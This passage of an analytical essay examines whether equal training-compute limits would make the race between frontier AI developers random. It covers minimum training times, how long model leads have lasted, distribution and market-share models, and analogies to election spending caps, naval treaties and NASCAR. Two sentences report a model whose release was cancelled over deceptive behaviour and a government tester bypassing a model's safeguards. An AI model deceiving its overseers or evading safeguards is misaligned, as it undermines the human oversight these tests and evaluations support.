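Adding chips can't shorten a run forever. A model learns in steps: it processes a batch of tokens, training updates its weights, and the next step starts from the new weights. The steps therefore have to follow one another. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) derives a minimum training time from this. If a matrix multiplication takes at least t seconds however many chips share it, a model with L layers and N parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter in batches of b tokens, needs at least

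80·N·L·t/b

seconds. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would train about 2.9 trillion parameters. With 150 layers, 10 microseconds per multiplication and batches of 4 million tokens, which are only illustrative values, the minimum is about one day.

Chips start to waste time long before that point. When a million of them share a batch, each has little to do between exchanges of data, so its useful speed drops. If it dropped by half, the 29-day run would take 58 days. Bigger batches give the chips more work and reduce the number of steps, but beyond some size the extra tokens in each batch improve the model less. Without a compute limit, a developer might accept that waste to save time. Under a limit, the wasted operations use up part of the allowed compute, so training faster this way produces a weaker model.

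Reinforcement learning is harder to speed up because a model writes each attempt one token after another. If attempts run to 100,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second, a round takes about 17 minutes, and 2,000 rounds in a row take 23 days, no matter how many chips the developer uses. Developers can overlap the rounds, but then some attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

A fast developer can also use its speed to start later. With a million chips, it could wait 260 days and still finish when its rival does. If methods for runs of this size improve 1.5- to 2.5-fold a year, the range of the historical estimates, it would then train with methods 1.3 to 1.9 times as efficient as its rival's. By the estimates based on Mertens and colleagues' data, it would have the better model 56% to 74% of the time. The real advantage is probably smaller, because the slower developer can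 adopt some improvements partway through its run.

### When training ends, internal use begins and customers get the model

Finishing training first doesn't guarantee releasing first. Suppose one developer trains on a million chips and finishes on day 29, while another trains on 300,000 and finishes on day 96. If the first tests its model for 90 days and the second for 14, the second releases on day 110 and the first on day 119. But the first may have been using its model for research since about day 29, more than two months before the second finished training.

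Developers differ in how they handle the time between training and release, and the same developer can differ from one model to the next. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in late June 2026 for trusted partners only, as Latent.Space's *[AINews] OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol / Terra / Luna* (2026) reported, and Epoch AI dates its release to 9 July. In September, GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations first and to all paying users over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI did not release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that the company scrapped the release because the model didn't meet safety standards.

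A developer can save time by releasing a model before outsiders have finished testing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found a method in six hours that bypassed all of the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and released the model, although the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. GPT-5.5 Pro then led Epoch AI's index for 47 days, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. If OpenAI had delayed the release by seven weeks for further testing, GPT-5.5 Pro would never have led the index.

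A developer may also have reasons to keep its best model from the public for longer. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models an AI company that can release a model to everyone or give it to defenders first, which leaves attackers one generation behind. In this setup, defenders benefit from the lead, while giving both sides the same improvement leads to more attacks and leaves defenders no better off. The paper applies this analysis to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the general public.

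Restricted models also make it hard to tell who is ahead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5. Even the public Fable 5 was hard to score, because its safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks in one index to a weaker model.

### Moving first or waiting

Economists have studied for decades how much a head start helps in a race for an invention. In the patent-race models of around 1980, each firm decides once how much to invest. In a simple version, each firm has a fixed chance of success per month, regardless of past work. If both firms have a 5% chance, a one-month head start raises the first firm's chance of winning only from 50% to 52.5%.

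Every day of training brings a run closer to completion, which makes its finish more predictable. Fudenberg and Koh review race models from 1983 onwards in which firms can watch each other's progress and respond. In these models, a firm that falls even slightly behind may drop out if the leader would notice any attempt to catch up and could always stay ahead, which is called preemption. The follower keeps going if it might overtake before the leader notices, or if the next stage of the race lets it leapfrog the leader. AI developers hide much of their progress and start a new generation of models every few months, so a small lead is unlikely to make a well-funded rival give up.

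Preemption can also push a developer to deploy a model before it is safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) studies two players who can each wait or move first. Let F be the value of moving first, S the value of coming second, p the probability of a catastrophe and D its cost to each player. A player is indifferent between leading and following when

F − p·D = S − p·D

If a player expects the same risk whoever deploys, the catastrophe term cancels, and even an enormous D does not discourage it from moving first. If the rival would have waited and made its system safer, p is lower on the right-hand side, so D does affect the decision. Liability that falls only on the first mover, which the paper also considers, has a similar effect.

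In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms advance at the same speed, so it addresses how far they go rather than who arrives first. When firms learn of each other's decisions after a delay, each would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has. If each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop, both race until disaster strikes. If they have moderate trust that the other will stop, slightly faster monitoring can make the outcome worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

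Rivals often can't see what a developer has built until it is released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this delay by assuming that internal capabilities become visible, earn profits and create risk only after a lag. A developer that has finished a stronger model but not released it therefore looks the same to its rivals as one that has stopped.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts a price on arriving late. Each AI company chooses what share of its compute to spend on research, and that choice determines its arrival date, T. Its chance of winning the commercial prize is

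e^(−κT) / Σ e^(−κTₘ)

where the sum covers all the companies and κ measures how much the prize depends on dates. Each month of head start multiplies the odds against a rival by e^κ. If κ is zero the prize is a lottery, and if κ is very large the first to arrive almost always wins. The table applies the formula to two companies, for leads of various lengths.

| Lead | κ = 0.075 per month | κ = 0.5 | κ = 3 |
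|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 50.5% | 53% | 69% |
| 1 month | 52% | 62% | 95% |
| 260 days | 65% | 99% | almost 100% |

Gan sets κ to 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds of winning by 2.5. A company that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time. Gan didn't estimate κ from market data, but chose it so that three racing companies would each put half their compute into research, as in a scenario by the AI Futures Project. This choice assumes that the prize makes up half of what is at stake. With a smaller prize, κ would have to be higher to produce the same race.

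Even this modest value produces a fast race. The three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months if they jointly chose one research share. A company that halved its research share on its own would arrive about four months later, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to 27%. Gan leaves out revenue earned along the way and holds each company's research share fixed, so no company can respond when a rival pulls ahead.

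### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI's index gives the release date and score of each model that set a record. The table shows how long each company then held the lead. The September date comes from OpenAI's system card, and the last two rows come from later updates to the index.

| Company | Model that took the lead | Date | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
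| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 86 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 67 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | about 8 |

The last lead had ended by 17 November, when OpenAI's new model was roughly level with Fable 5.2 at the top of the index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

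OpenAI led for 663 of the 796 days, but it kept extending its lead with new models, so its time in the lead overstates how long any one model went unmatched. For the 13 record-setting models up to Fable 5, the median time until another company released a model with at least the same score was 103 days, and the range was 16 to 216 days.

The shortest leads reflect release schedules more than who was ahead. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the previous record by 2 points, or about seven weeks of progress at the usual pace, yet o3 overtook it after 16 days. OpenAI can't have trained o3 in response, because it had shown results from an early version in December 2024, more than three months before Google's release. It also can't have built GPT-6.2 Astra in the eight days after Fable 5.2 appeared.

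Whether Anthropic's November lead ended depends on the measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) still ranked GPT-6.2 Astra behind Fable 5.2, although Astra led on robotics and on building interactive 3D experiences. A week later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of economically valuable work but called it bad at software engineering. GPT-6 Astra's September lead was also partial. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts it 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but 3 points behind on software engineering.

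Developers that publish their models' weights are further behind. Moonshot, which usually publishes its weights, released Kimi K3 133 days after GPT-5.4 Pro had reached the same level. The lag was 189 days for the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The leader's closest rivals usually catch up well before anyone can download a comparable model.

### When a few weeks could decide the race

An eight-day lead matters very little in a race to have the best model on a given date, unless that date falls within those eight days. If developers are competing for the largest market, the value of a lead depends on whether customers who choose the first model stay with it when a better one comes out. When customers can switch easily, κ is low, and even a 260-day head start leaves the slower developer with a reasonable chance.

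Imitation also reduces a lead. In Gan's model, if every company published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and there would be no race. Imitation takes longer in practice. But if rivals match a new AI model in about 100 days, releasing it a week late matters much less than having the next one ready. A developer can delay imitation by keeping a model internal, but it gives up the revenue from that model until release.

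Finishing training early is more valuable when a developer can use the new model in its own research, but at today's pace the added benefit is modest. If a better model makes research 30% faster, having it a month before a rival adds about nine days of progress. The rival could easily make that up by shortening its testing period.

The same one-month gap could be decisive if AI progress became much faster. Gan assumes that research at the end of the 18 months is ten times as productive as at the start for the same compute. By Gan's equations, a company one month behind trails at the start by about 1% of the distance between the two milestones, and by 25% when the leader reaches the second. A company eight days behind trails by 8% at that point. Whether the gap then lasts depends on what the leader can do with its model before the rival reaches the second milestone too. For instance, the leader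 might find a much better training method or make its systems harder to attack.

Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* makes a similar argument about the seven-month American lead over China. Even a short lead gives the government and companies time to strengthen their defences before others have the same capabilities. A few days would rarely be enough, since organisations need time to install fixes, but a few months might be.

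A developer with many more chips than its rivals would therefore benefit most from training faster if the race is to automate AI research, because it could start using its model as soon as training ended, whatever the release date. A compute limit on each run wouldn't remove this head start, but a low limit would reduce it from months to weeks. The waiting period that the AI Futures Project suggests for automating research wouldn't remove it either, because the developer that finished training first would also finish waiting first.

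## Distribution to users

The developer with the best model can lose the market to a rival whose weaker model is cheaper, better known or already on people's phones. A limit on training compute doesn't restrict any of these advantages, and they may matter more if the limit brings the models closer in quality.

### Users and revenue in late 2026

OpenAI has the most users, but Anthropic earned much more revenue from July to September with far fewer consumers. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of whom pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Google's Gemini app has just over 1 billion monthly users, according to Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Counting users by the month gives a higher number than counting by the week for the same amount of use.

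| Assistant | Users | Company's AI revenue, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | More than 1.2 billion a week | $10 billion |
| Gemini (Google) | 1 billion a month | No separate figure |
| Claude (Anthropic) | No comparable figure | $17 billion |
| Muse (Meta) | More than 10 million accounts | No separate figure |

The figure for OpenAI's revenue comes from 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Anthropic's comes from its stock-market filing, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Google sells Gemini to businesses through Google Cloud, whose revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). But that figure also includes revenue from renting out computers, some of them to Anthropic.

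The two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full price customers pay through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar they collected for Anthropic in 2025, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. If cloud partners still handled about half of Anthropic's sales at the same fee, subtracting their share would lower the $17 billion to $15.7 billion. So the accounting difference explains only a small part of Anthropic's lead.

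About half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, or only $4 or $5 per weekly user over three months. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, and some use its models very heavily. An analyst at the research firm Emarketer, quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, thought Claude had a solid base among businesses but wasn't competitive as a consumer platform. If developers are competing for the largest market, it therefore matters whether that market is measured by users or revenue.

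### Products people already use

Meta is the clearest recent case of a company finding users without the best model. On 8 September, it announced Muse, a personal agent that can shop and handle email, in *Introducing Muse* (2026). By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Yet Artificial Analysis later scored Meta's Muse Wonder model at 44 on its Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. That score doesn't cover Muse Wonder Full, a stronger version. But Meta introduced both Muse Wonder models about five weeks after the agent, so many people probably signed up before either was available.

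Meta could advertise Muse to people who already use Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. These apps have an average of 3.64 billion daily users worldwide (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Muse is also free for most people, because Meta plans to earn money by charging businesses a fee on sales that the agent helps complete (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*).

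Meta's apps helped Muse find its first users quickly, but they haven't made it a serious rival to ChatGPT yet. About a quarter of the people who set up Muse use it every day, according to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, so it had perhaps 2.5 million daily users. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT added 200 million weekly users worldwide, according to its consumer product lead in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has no phone operating system or social network, but it has the best-known brand.

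Google has more places to put an assistant, including Android phones, its search engine and its office software. It also began paying Samsung in January 2025 to preinstall Gemini on its phones, according to a Google executive's testimony in the US government's antitrust case over Google Search. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Gemini models would help power a new version of Siri.

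A quality lead might decide who wins a deal like Apple's, and with it access to hundreds of millions of people, because Apple can test the candidates more carefully than most iPhone owners would. But Apple also considers price, privacy and whether the supplier has enough chips.

### What changing the default does

The best causal evidence on defaults comes from web search. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues, describes a field experiment with American desktop users. The experiment tested three reasons people might stay with Google instead of using Microsoft's Bing.

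When some Google users had to choose a search engine from a list, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. The effort of changing a setting was therefore probably not what kept most people on Google.

Other Google users accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks, and 33% of them wanted to keep using it afterwards. They had evidently underestimated Bing, and a choice screen couldn't correct that because it didn't give them any experience of using it.

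Allcott and colleagues also changed some users' default from Google to Bing. Many didn't change it back, which fits inattention better than a considered preference. In their model, correcting users' beliefs and removing these frictions would together raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points.

For AI assistants, this suggests that a developer gains more from getting people to try its model than from appearing on a list. A preinstalled assistant that opens by itself gets that trial without the user seeking it out. The comparison with search is imperfect because people can keep several assistants on one phone and use each for different tasks. But an assistant that remembers months of conversations is harder to leave than a search engine. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task as time passes, so leaving may become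 harder.

Judge Amit Mehta found that Google illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly through exclusive default contracts. The remedies he chose in September 2025 bar exclusive contracts for the Gemini app as well as for search, so a phone maker that preinstalls Gemini must be free to offer a rival too. But Google may still pay for placement. Mehta worried that a ban on payments would hurt phone makers and browser companies, and he thought AI companies were better able to compete with Google than traditional search companies had been for years. In December 2025, he limited default contracts to one year.

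The ruling makes it harder for Google to shut rivals out for long, but developers can still pay for default placement. A rich developer can therefore buy an advantage unrelated to the quality of its model.

### Selling through the clouds

Businesses often buy models through the cloud company they already use. This spares them from negotiating a new contract, approving a new supplier or moving their data. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Claude this way (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Cloud marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue rose from 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option*).

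This channel makes distribution less unequal because developers that don't own a cloud can use it, but it also makes them dependent on the cloud companies. In Anthropic's case, those companies also supply its chips, own part of it and sell competing models. According to 龙, Anthropic warns in its filing that they can see its prices and terms, which may affect how much compute they allocate to it and how hard they promote Claude. When models are nearly equal, a small change in how a cloud company ranks or recommends them could redirect a lot of revenue.

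### How readily businesses switch

There is good evidence against giving distribution too much weight. Businesses can send requests to another model by changing a few lines of code. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 technology executives in 2025 and found that 37% used five or more models. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), the economist Andrey Fradkin studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many models through one connection. New models won users quickly, and their use levelled off within weeks. Applications often used several models at once.

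Contracts don't lock in many customers either. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that businesses paying by usage supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Much of that revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic now offers discounts to customers who commit to a minimum for several years.

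Some evidence from the third quarter of 2026 suggests that customers moved to the better model. OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled in three months, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credits demand for its newer models and business products. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to Claude Opus models that people disliked and to OpenAI's impressive Astra.

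GPT-6 Astra can't explain much of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue growth, because OpenAI released it on 3 September, less than four weeks before the quarter ended. OpenAI also cut its prices aggressively, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so quality wasn't the only thing that changed. Anthropic still added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue, compared with OpenAI's $3.3 billion. Some customers may have moved work to OpenAI, but there was no general move away from Claude.

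Surveys suggest that few businesses switch model suppliers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found in mid-2025 that only 11% of businesses had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. Yet it estimated that OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 25%, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 32%. The market was growing so fast that a developer could overtake its rivals by winning most of the new work, even if few existing customers switched.

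Unlike those who expect quick switching, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that switching costs last, because companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deep into the systems they use to test and release software. A benchmark lead, it argues, loses half its value in six to 12 months. Lasting switching costs are plausible for large companies with strict approval rules. But coding agents can do much of the work of moving to a competitor, so switching costs may fall as the agents improve.

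### Price and enough chips

A developer can also win customers by charging less. Anthropic estimates that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. OpenAI can afford its price cuts only because investors cover its losses. 凤凰网 reports that its operating loss reached $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue.

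It isn't clear how strongly customers respond to price. *State of AI* (2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But the more expensive models are usually better, so this is weak evidence of how customers choose between equally good models at different prices, which is the more relevant case under a tight compute limit.

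Serving customers also takes chips, and a developer that runs out of them has to turn people away, slow its answers or raise prices. If everyone prefers one developer's model but the developer can serve only 60% of them, the other 40% must use something else. Anthropic had to buy compute at short notice in the third quarter, at a much higher price than under its long-term contracts. The $5 billion cost led to an operating loss that quarter, after a profit in the second, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

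A training limit would free some chips for serving customers, though perhaps not many. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers and $9.7 billion on compute for research. These add up to more than the total compute spending implied by the filing's other figures, so the $9.7 billion may already include the $2.4 billion. Serving customers took about a quarter of the total if it does, and about a fifth if it doesn't. If final training runs used a tenth of research spending, roughly OpenAI's share in 2024 by Denain and Wu's estimate, a limit that halved their compute would free enough to serve 15% to 20% more customers.

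A cap on all research compute would have a much bigger effect. Under the 15% cap in Larsen and Dean's example, Anthropic could more than triple the compute it devotes to customers, assuming all its research counts as capabilities work. Every developer would have spare chips at the same time, so prices would probably fall sharply. The advantage would go to whoever had the most chips and the cheapest power.

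If the compute for each training run were limited, developers might prefer to use the freed chips for experiments. The choice would depend partly on what each developer is trying to achieve. A company trying to be the first to automate AI research would have little reason to use the chips to serve free users, but Meta, which is building capacity to serve over a billion people, might use them that way.

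### A worked example of market share

Economists often describe how customers divide between products with a logit model, in which each person chooses whatever suits them best and tastes vary at random. Suppose developer A has the better model and developer B has better distribution. B's market share is

1/(1 + e^(a·g − d))

where g is how far B's model trails in points on a capability index, a is how much customers care about each point, and d is B's fixed distribution advantage. Let a be 0.2 and d be 1. Preinstallation and a familiar brand are then worth as much to B as 5 points of capability, or about four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

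The last column of the table shows a different kind of advantage, in which 30% of customers use B without ever comparing models and the rest choose with no bias towards either developer.

| B's quality deficit | Equal distribution | B has an advantage worth 5 points | 30% of customers never compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 5% | 12% | 33% |
| 10 points | 12% | 27% | 38% |
| 5 points | 27% | 50% | 49% |
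| 2 points | 40% | 65% | 58% |
| 0 points | 50% | 73% | 65% |

B's distribution advantage multiplies its odds of winning a customer by 2.7, but this wins fewer customers when A's model is much better. When B's model is 10 points behind, the advantage adds 15 percentage points to B's share. When it is 2 points behind, the advantage adds about 25, because many more people are close to indifferent between the models, and B gets most of the market despite having the worse model.

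If a compute limit narrowed B's deficit from 10 points to 2, B's share would rise from 27% to 65%. With equal distribution, the same change would raise B's share from 12% to 40%, so more than two-thirds of the gain would come from B's better relative quality. The inattentive customers make B's share less sensitive to the limit because they use B whatever the gap is.

These values are invented, and the true value of a probably varies widely between customers. Someone who asks for recipes may not notice a 5-point gap, while a company that runs agents on difficult software may notice a 2-point gap. If each point mattered 2.5 times as much to such companies, that 2-point gap would cancel B's advantage and leave the two developers with equal shares. Distribution therefore probably matters more among consumers than among the businesses that supply most of Anthropic's revenue.

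The limit also has to narrow the gap for any of this to happen. If A leads because it uses more training compute, an equal limit removes the cause of its lead. If A leads through better methods, its lead could survive the limit, and B's distribution would be worth about as much as before. One company could also have both advantages. Google has its own models, chips, cloud and phone software, so if an equal limit made its models as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, it would probably gain customers from both.

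Developers can also put the money they save on training into distribution. Because default contracts last one year, rivals can bid for Google's placements every year, and a compute limit would not cap those bids. Competition for consumers might then more closely resemble the original all-pay auction without a cap, except that phone makers would collect the money and losing bidders would pay nothing.

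## What happened in other contests with binding limits

No frontier developer has raced under a compute limit, and the small public contests with fixed training compute differ greatly from a race between companies. Parliamentary candidates, navies and racing teams, however, have all competed under limits that applied to everyone. Those contests are the best available guide to what might decide the race instead of the coin flip, at least where the limited resource mattered and contestants reached the limit.

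### Election spending in Britain and Brazil

Britain has limited what parliamentary candidates may spend since 1883, when Parliament reacted to an exceptionally corrupt and expensive election. Fouirnaies (2016), in *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Electoral Competition?*, collected records of more than 58,000 candidacies from 1885 to 2010. The law set each constituency's limit by a formula:

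limit = a + b·E + c·K + d·E·K

E is the number of electors, and K is 1 in a county constituency (usually rural) and 0 in a borough. Parliament changed the other four numbers twelve times.

Fouirnaies uses reforms that cut county limits more than borough limits, and compares how competition then changed in each. Simply comparing places with high and low limits would be misleading, because counties differ from boroughs in many other ways. The Liberals, the Conservatives and Labour each introduced one of the three major reforms, so no single party designed them all to suit itself. MPs justified the cuts by pointing to better rural transport, which might have changed elections too, but the results hold when Fouirnaies allows counties and boroughs to follow separate trends.

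The table gives the estimated effect of raising the limit by £100,000 in 2018 prices.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Average spending per candidate | +£43,000 |
| Number of candidates | −0.37 |
| Incumbent's share of spending | +12.8 percentage points |
| Incumbent's share of votes | +14.7 percentage points |

Tighter limits therefore helped challengers. But £100,000 is a very large change, more than twice the average limit of £38,000. If the effect is proportional, cutting the limit by £20,000 would take about 3 points off the incumbent's vote share. That could decide a close seat, but it wouldn't leave most elections to chance. Part of the drop may come from extra candidates splitting the vote, which doesn't necessarily narrow the incumbent's lead over the strongest challenger.

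Fouirnaies also compares the same candidates before and after they held office. On average, incumbency added 2.5 points to a candidate's vote share, and this advantage grew by about 2 points for each £100,000 increase in the spending limit. Extrapolating to a limit of zero leaves a small advantage of 1.5 points, which is a rough estimate of the head start incumbents have regardless of money.

Only some British election candidates spent close to the limit. According to CEPR, a network of economists, average spending fell from 75% of the maximum between 1885 and 1911 to a third in recent times. Where the limit was £1 higher, Conservative and Liberal candidates spent about 70 pence more and Labour candidates only 30 pence more. Labour candidates probably more often ran out of money before reaching the limit, so it mainly restrained their better-funded opponents.

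Brazil's limits on mayoral campaign spending, in force from the 2016 election, offer a cleaner comparison. The rule that set them contained a sudden jump, so otherwise similar municipalities faced different limits. Avis and colleagues found that stricter limits made incumbents less likely to be re-elected and attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy and paid for less of their own campaigns. Stricter limits did not significantly improve education or health in the short run.

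Evidence from France is less favourable to this account. In *Spending Limits, Public Funding, and Election Outcomes*, Broberg, Pons and Tricaud (2022) also found that incumbents lost ground under rules that combined spending limits with public campaign funding. However, they attribute the losses to reimbursement of campaign costs, not to the limits, and they found no such effect in municipal elections. This suggests that funding challengers can matter more than limiting everyone's spending.

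### Why the limits didn't protect incumbents

In the head-start auctions, a rigid limit protects the contestant who would be ahead if everyone spent the same amount. In the British and Brazilian results, limits hurt incumbents instead, probably because money was their main advantage.

The model that Avis and colleagues use, which Fouirnaies also tests, makes that assumption. Each candidate i builds up a score of

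yᵢ = aᵢ·xᵢ + bᵢ·zᵢ

where xᵢ is official spending, which the law limits, and zᵢ is informal spending, which it doesn't. Informal spending is less effective, so bᵢ is smaller than aᵢ. A candidate's chance of winning is their share of the total score, as in a lottery. Incumbents raise money more cheaply than challengers but have no head start, so a limit takes away much of the only advantage they have.

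Adding a head start to a simpler version shows how the two predictions fit together. Suppose an incumbent values winning at 10 and a challenger values it at 6, which in this model has the same effect as cheaper fundraising. There is no informal spending, and the incumbent starts with a score of h. If both spend the limit, m, the incumbent wins with probability

(m + h)/(2m + h)

| Incumbent's head start | No limit | Limit of 1 | Limit of 0.25 |
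|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 62.5% | 52% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 60% | 75% |

Without a limit, the head start doesn't change the incumbent's chance of winning, because the incumbent spends that much less. A moderate limit helps the challenger by removing the incumbent's advantage in money. As the limit gets tighter, the head start makes up more of the total score, and eventually the incumbent is better off than with no limit. With a head start of 0.5, this happens once the limit falls below 0.75. Britain's figures look most like the middle row, with a small head start and limits that still allowed a real campaign.

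An AI developer with far more chips than its rivals resembles an incumbent who raises money easily. But a limit on training runs would probably hurt that developer less than spending limits hurt incumbents, because it has better substitutes for larger training runs than incumbents had for more spending.

### Cruisers built to 10,000 tons

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 comes closer to a limit on each training run. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy restricted the construction of battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers. Article XI limited other warships to 10,000 tons each, according to the text in parliamentary papers at the National Library of New Zealand. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that the treaty did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers or submarines a country could build.

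Navies soon built cruisers up to the limit. Before the treaty, many had been building smaller, faster cruisers with 6-inch guns. Afterwards they turned to 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns, and by 1931 the world had about 70 of them, by the rough count in U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931). The article argues that European navies' war experience gave them no reason to want such ships. The American navy felt it needed them because other navies had them and the treaty allowed no stronger cruiser. The article also says the treaty raised naval spending all round. This is one contemporary's judgment rather than a measurement, but Che and Gale found the same effect in theory.

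With the size fixed, designers competed over how to use it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, they made the treaty cruiser slower than many of the light cruisers it was supposed to catch, to give it heavier guns and let it take more damage. Navies also looked for other ship types that could beat it. Destroyers grew larger and faster, and their torpedoes gained range. A cruiser with 6-inch guns could fire two to three times as many shots per minute as one with 8-inch guns, which would help if it got close enough. The American navy considered a cruiser with a flight deck but never put it into production.

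Because the limit applied to each ship, a country could still gain an advantage by building more of them. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 prevented this by limiting total tonnage. According to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, the United States could have 180,000 tons of heavy cruisers, Britain 146,800 and Japan 108,400. That allowed 18 American ships of the maximum size but only 10 Japanese ones. Governments that began by limiting individual AI training runs might face the same pressure to limit total research compute, and the same argument over whether everyone should get an equal amount.

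The limits also seem to have pushed the American navy to innovate. In *Agents of Innovation*, reviewed by Pearlman (2010), the historian John Kuehn argues that the freeze on battleships left the navy stronger by 1941. Officers could no longer count on having a bigger fleet than their opponents, so they took ideas for reform seriously. A developer that has relied on the largest training runs might respond to a compute limit in the same way. If so, its work before the limit would be a poor guide to its skill at research.

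In August 1942, after the treaties had lapsed, Japanese ships attacked an Allied force at night near Savo Island in the Pacific. War on the Rocks, a defence website, reports that the Allied ships were ten years newer on average and outweighed the Japanese ones by more than 85%. The Allies also had better sensors, but they lost four heavy cruisers, all built under the treaty limits, while Japan lost no ships. The Japanese navy had practised night fighting and had the long-range Type 93 torpedo. War on the Rocks blames the Allied defeat on a broken chain of command and poorly trained crews.

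The American navy began adapting immediately. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Guadalcanal Proved Experimentation Works* describes how Rear Admiral Norman Scott drilled his ships in new formations for night combat. In November 1943, American destroyers used radar to win a one-sided night battle at Cape Saint George.

Japan won at Savo Island because of an advantage in training and tactics that was hard to see from outside. Someone who knew only the size and number of the ships would have predicted the wrong winner. An equal compute limit could make an AI race harder to forecast in the same way, because outsiders can estimate a developer's chip count more easily than the quality of its unpublished methods.

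The comparison is limited because one battle can't show how often the better-trained side won, and the two forces weren't equal in size. Still, the treaty resembles a compute limit in an important way. Each navy could move money and talent from building larger ships into weapons, training, numbers and new designs, much as a developer could move them from larger training runs into data and experiments.

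### Restricted engines at Daytona and Talladega

Stock-car racing is the best evidence that an equal limit can make results more random. In 1988, NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, began requiring restrictor plates at its faster events (O'Roark and Wood, 2004, *Safety at the Racetrack*). The plates reduce engine power, and NASCAR introduced them to make racing safer by slowing the cars. Every car at these races had to use one, so teams could no longer gain much of a lead through engine power.

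For each race since 1975, NASCAR's *Daytona has earned its reputation as a place where anything can happen* (2024) ranks drivers by their recent results before the race and checks how the top-ranked driver did.

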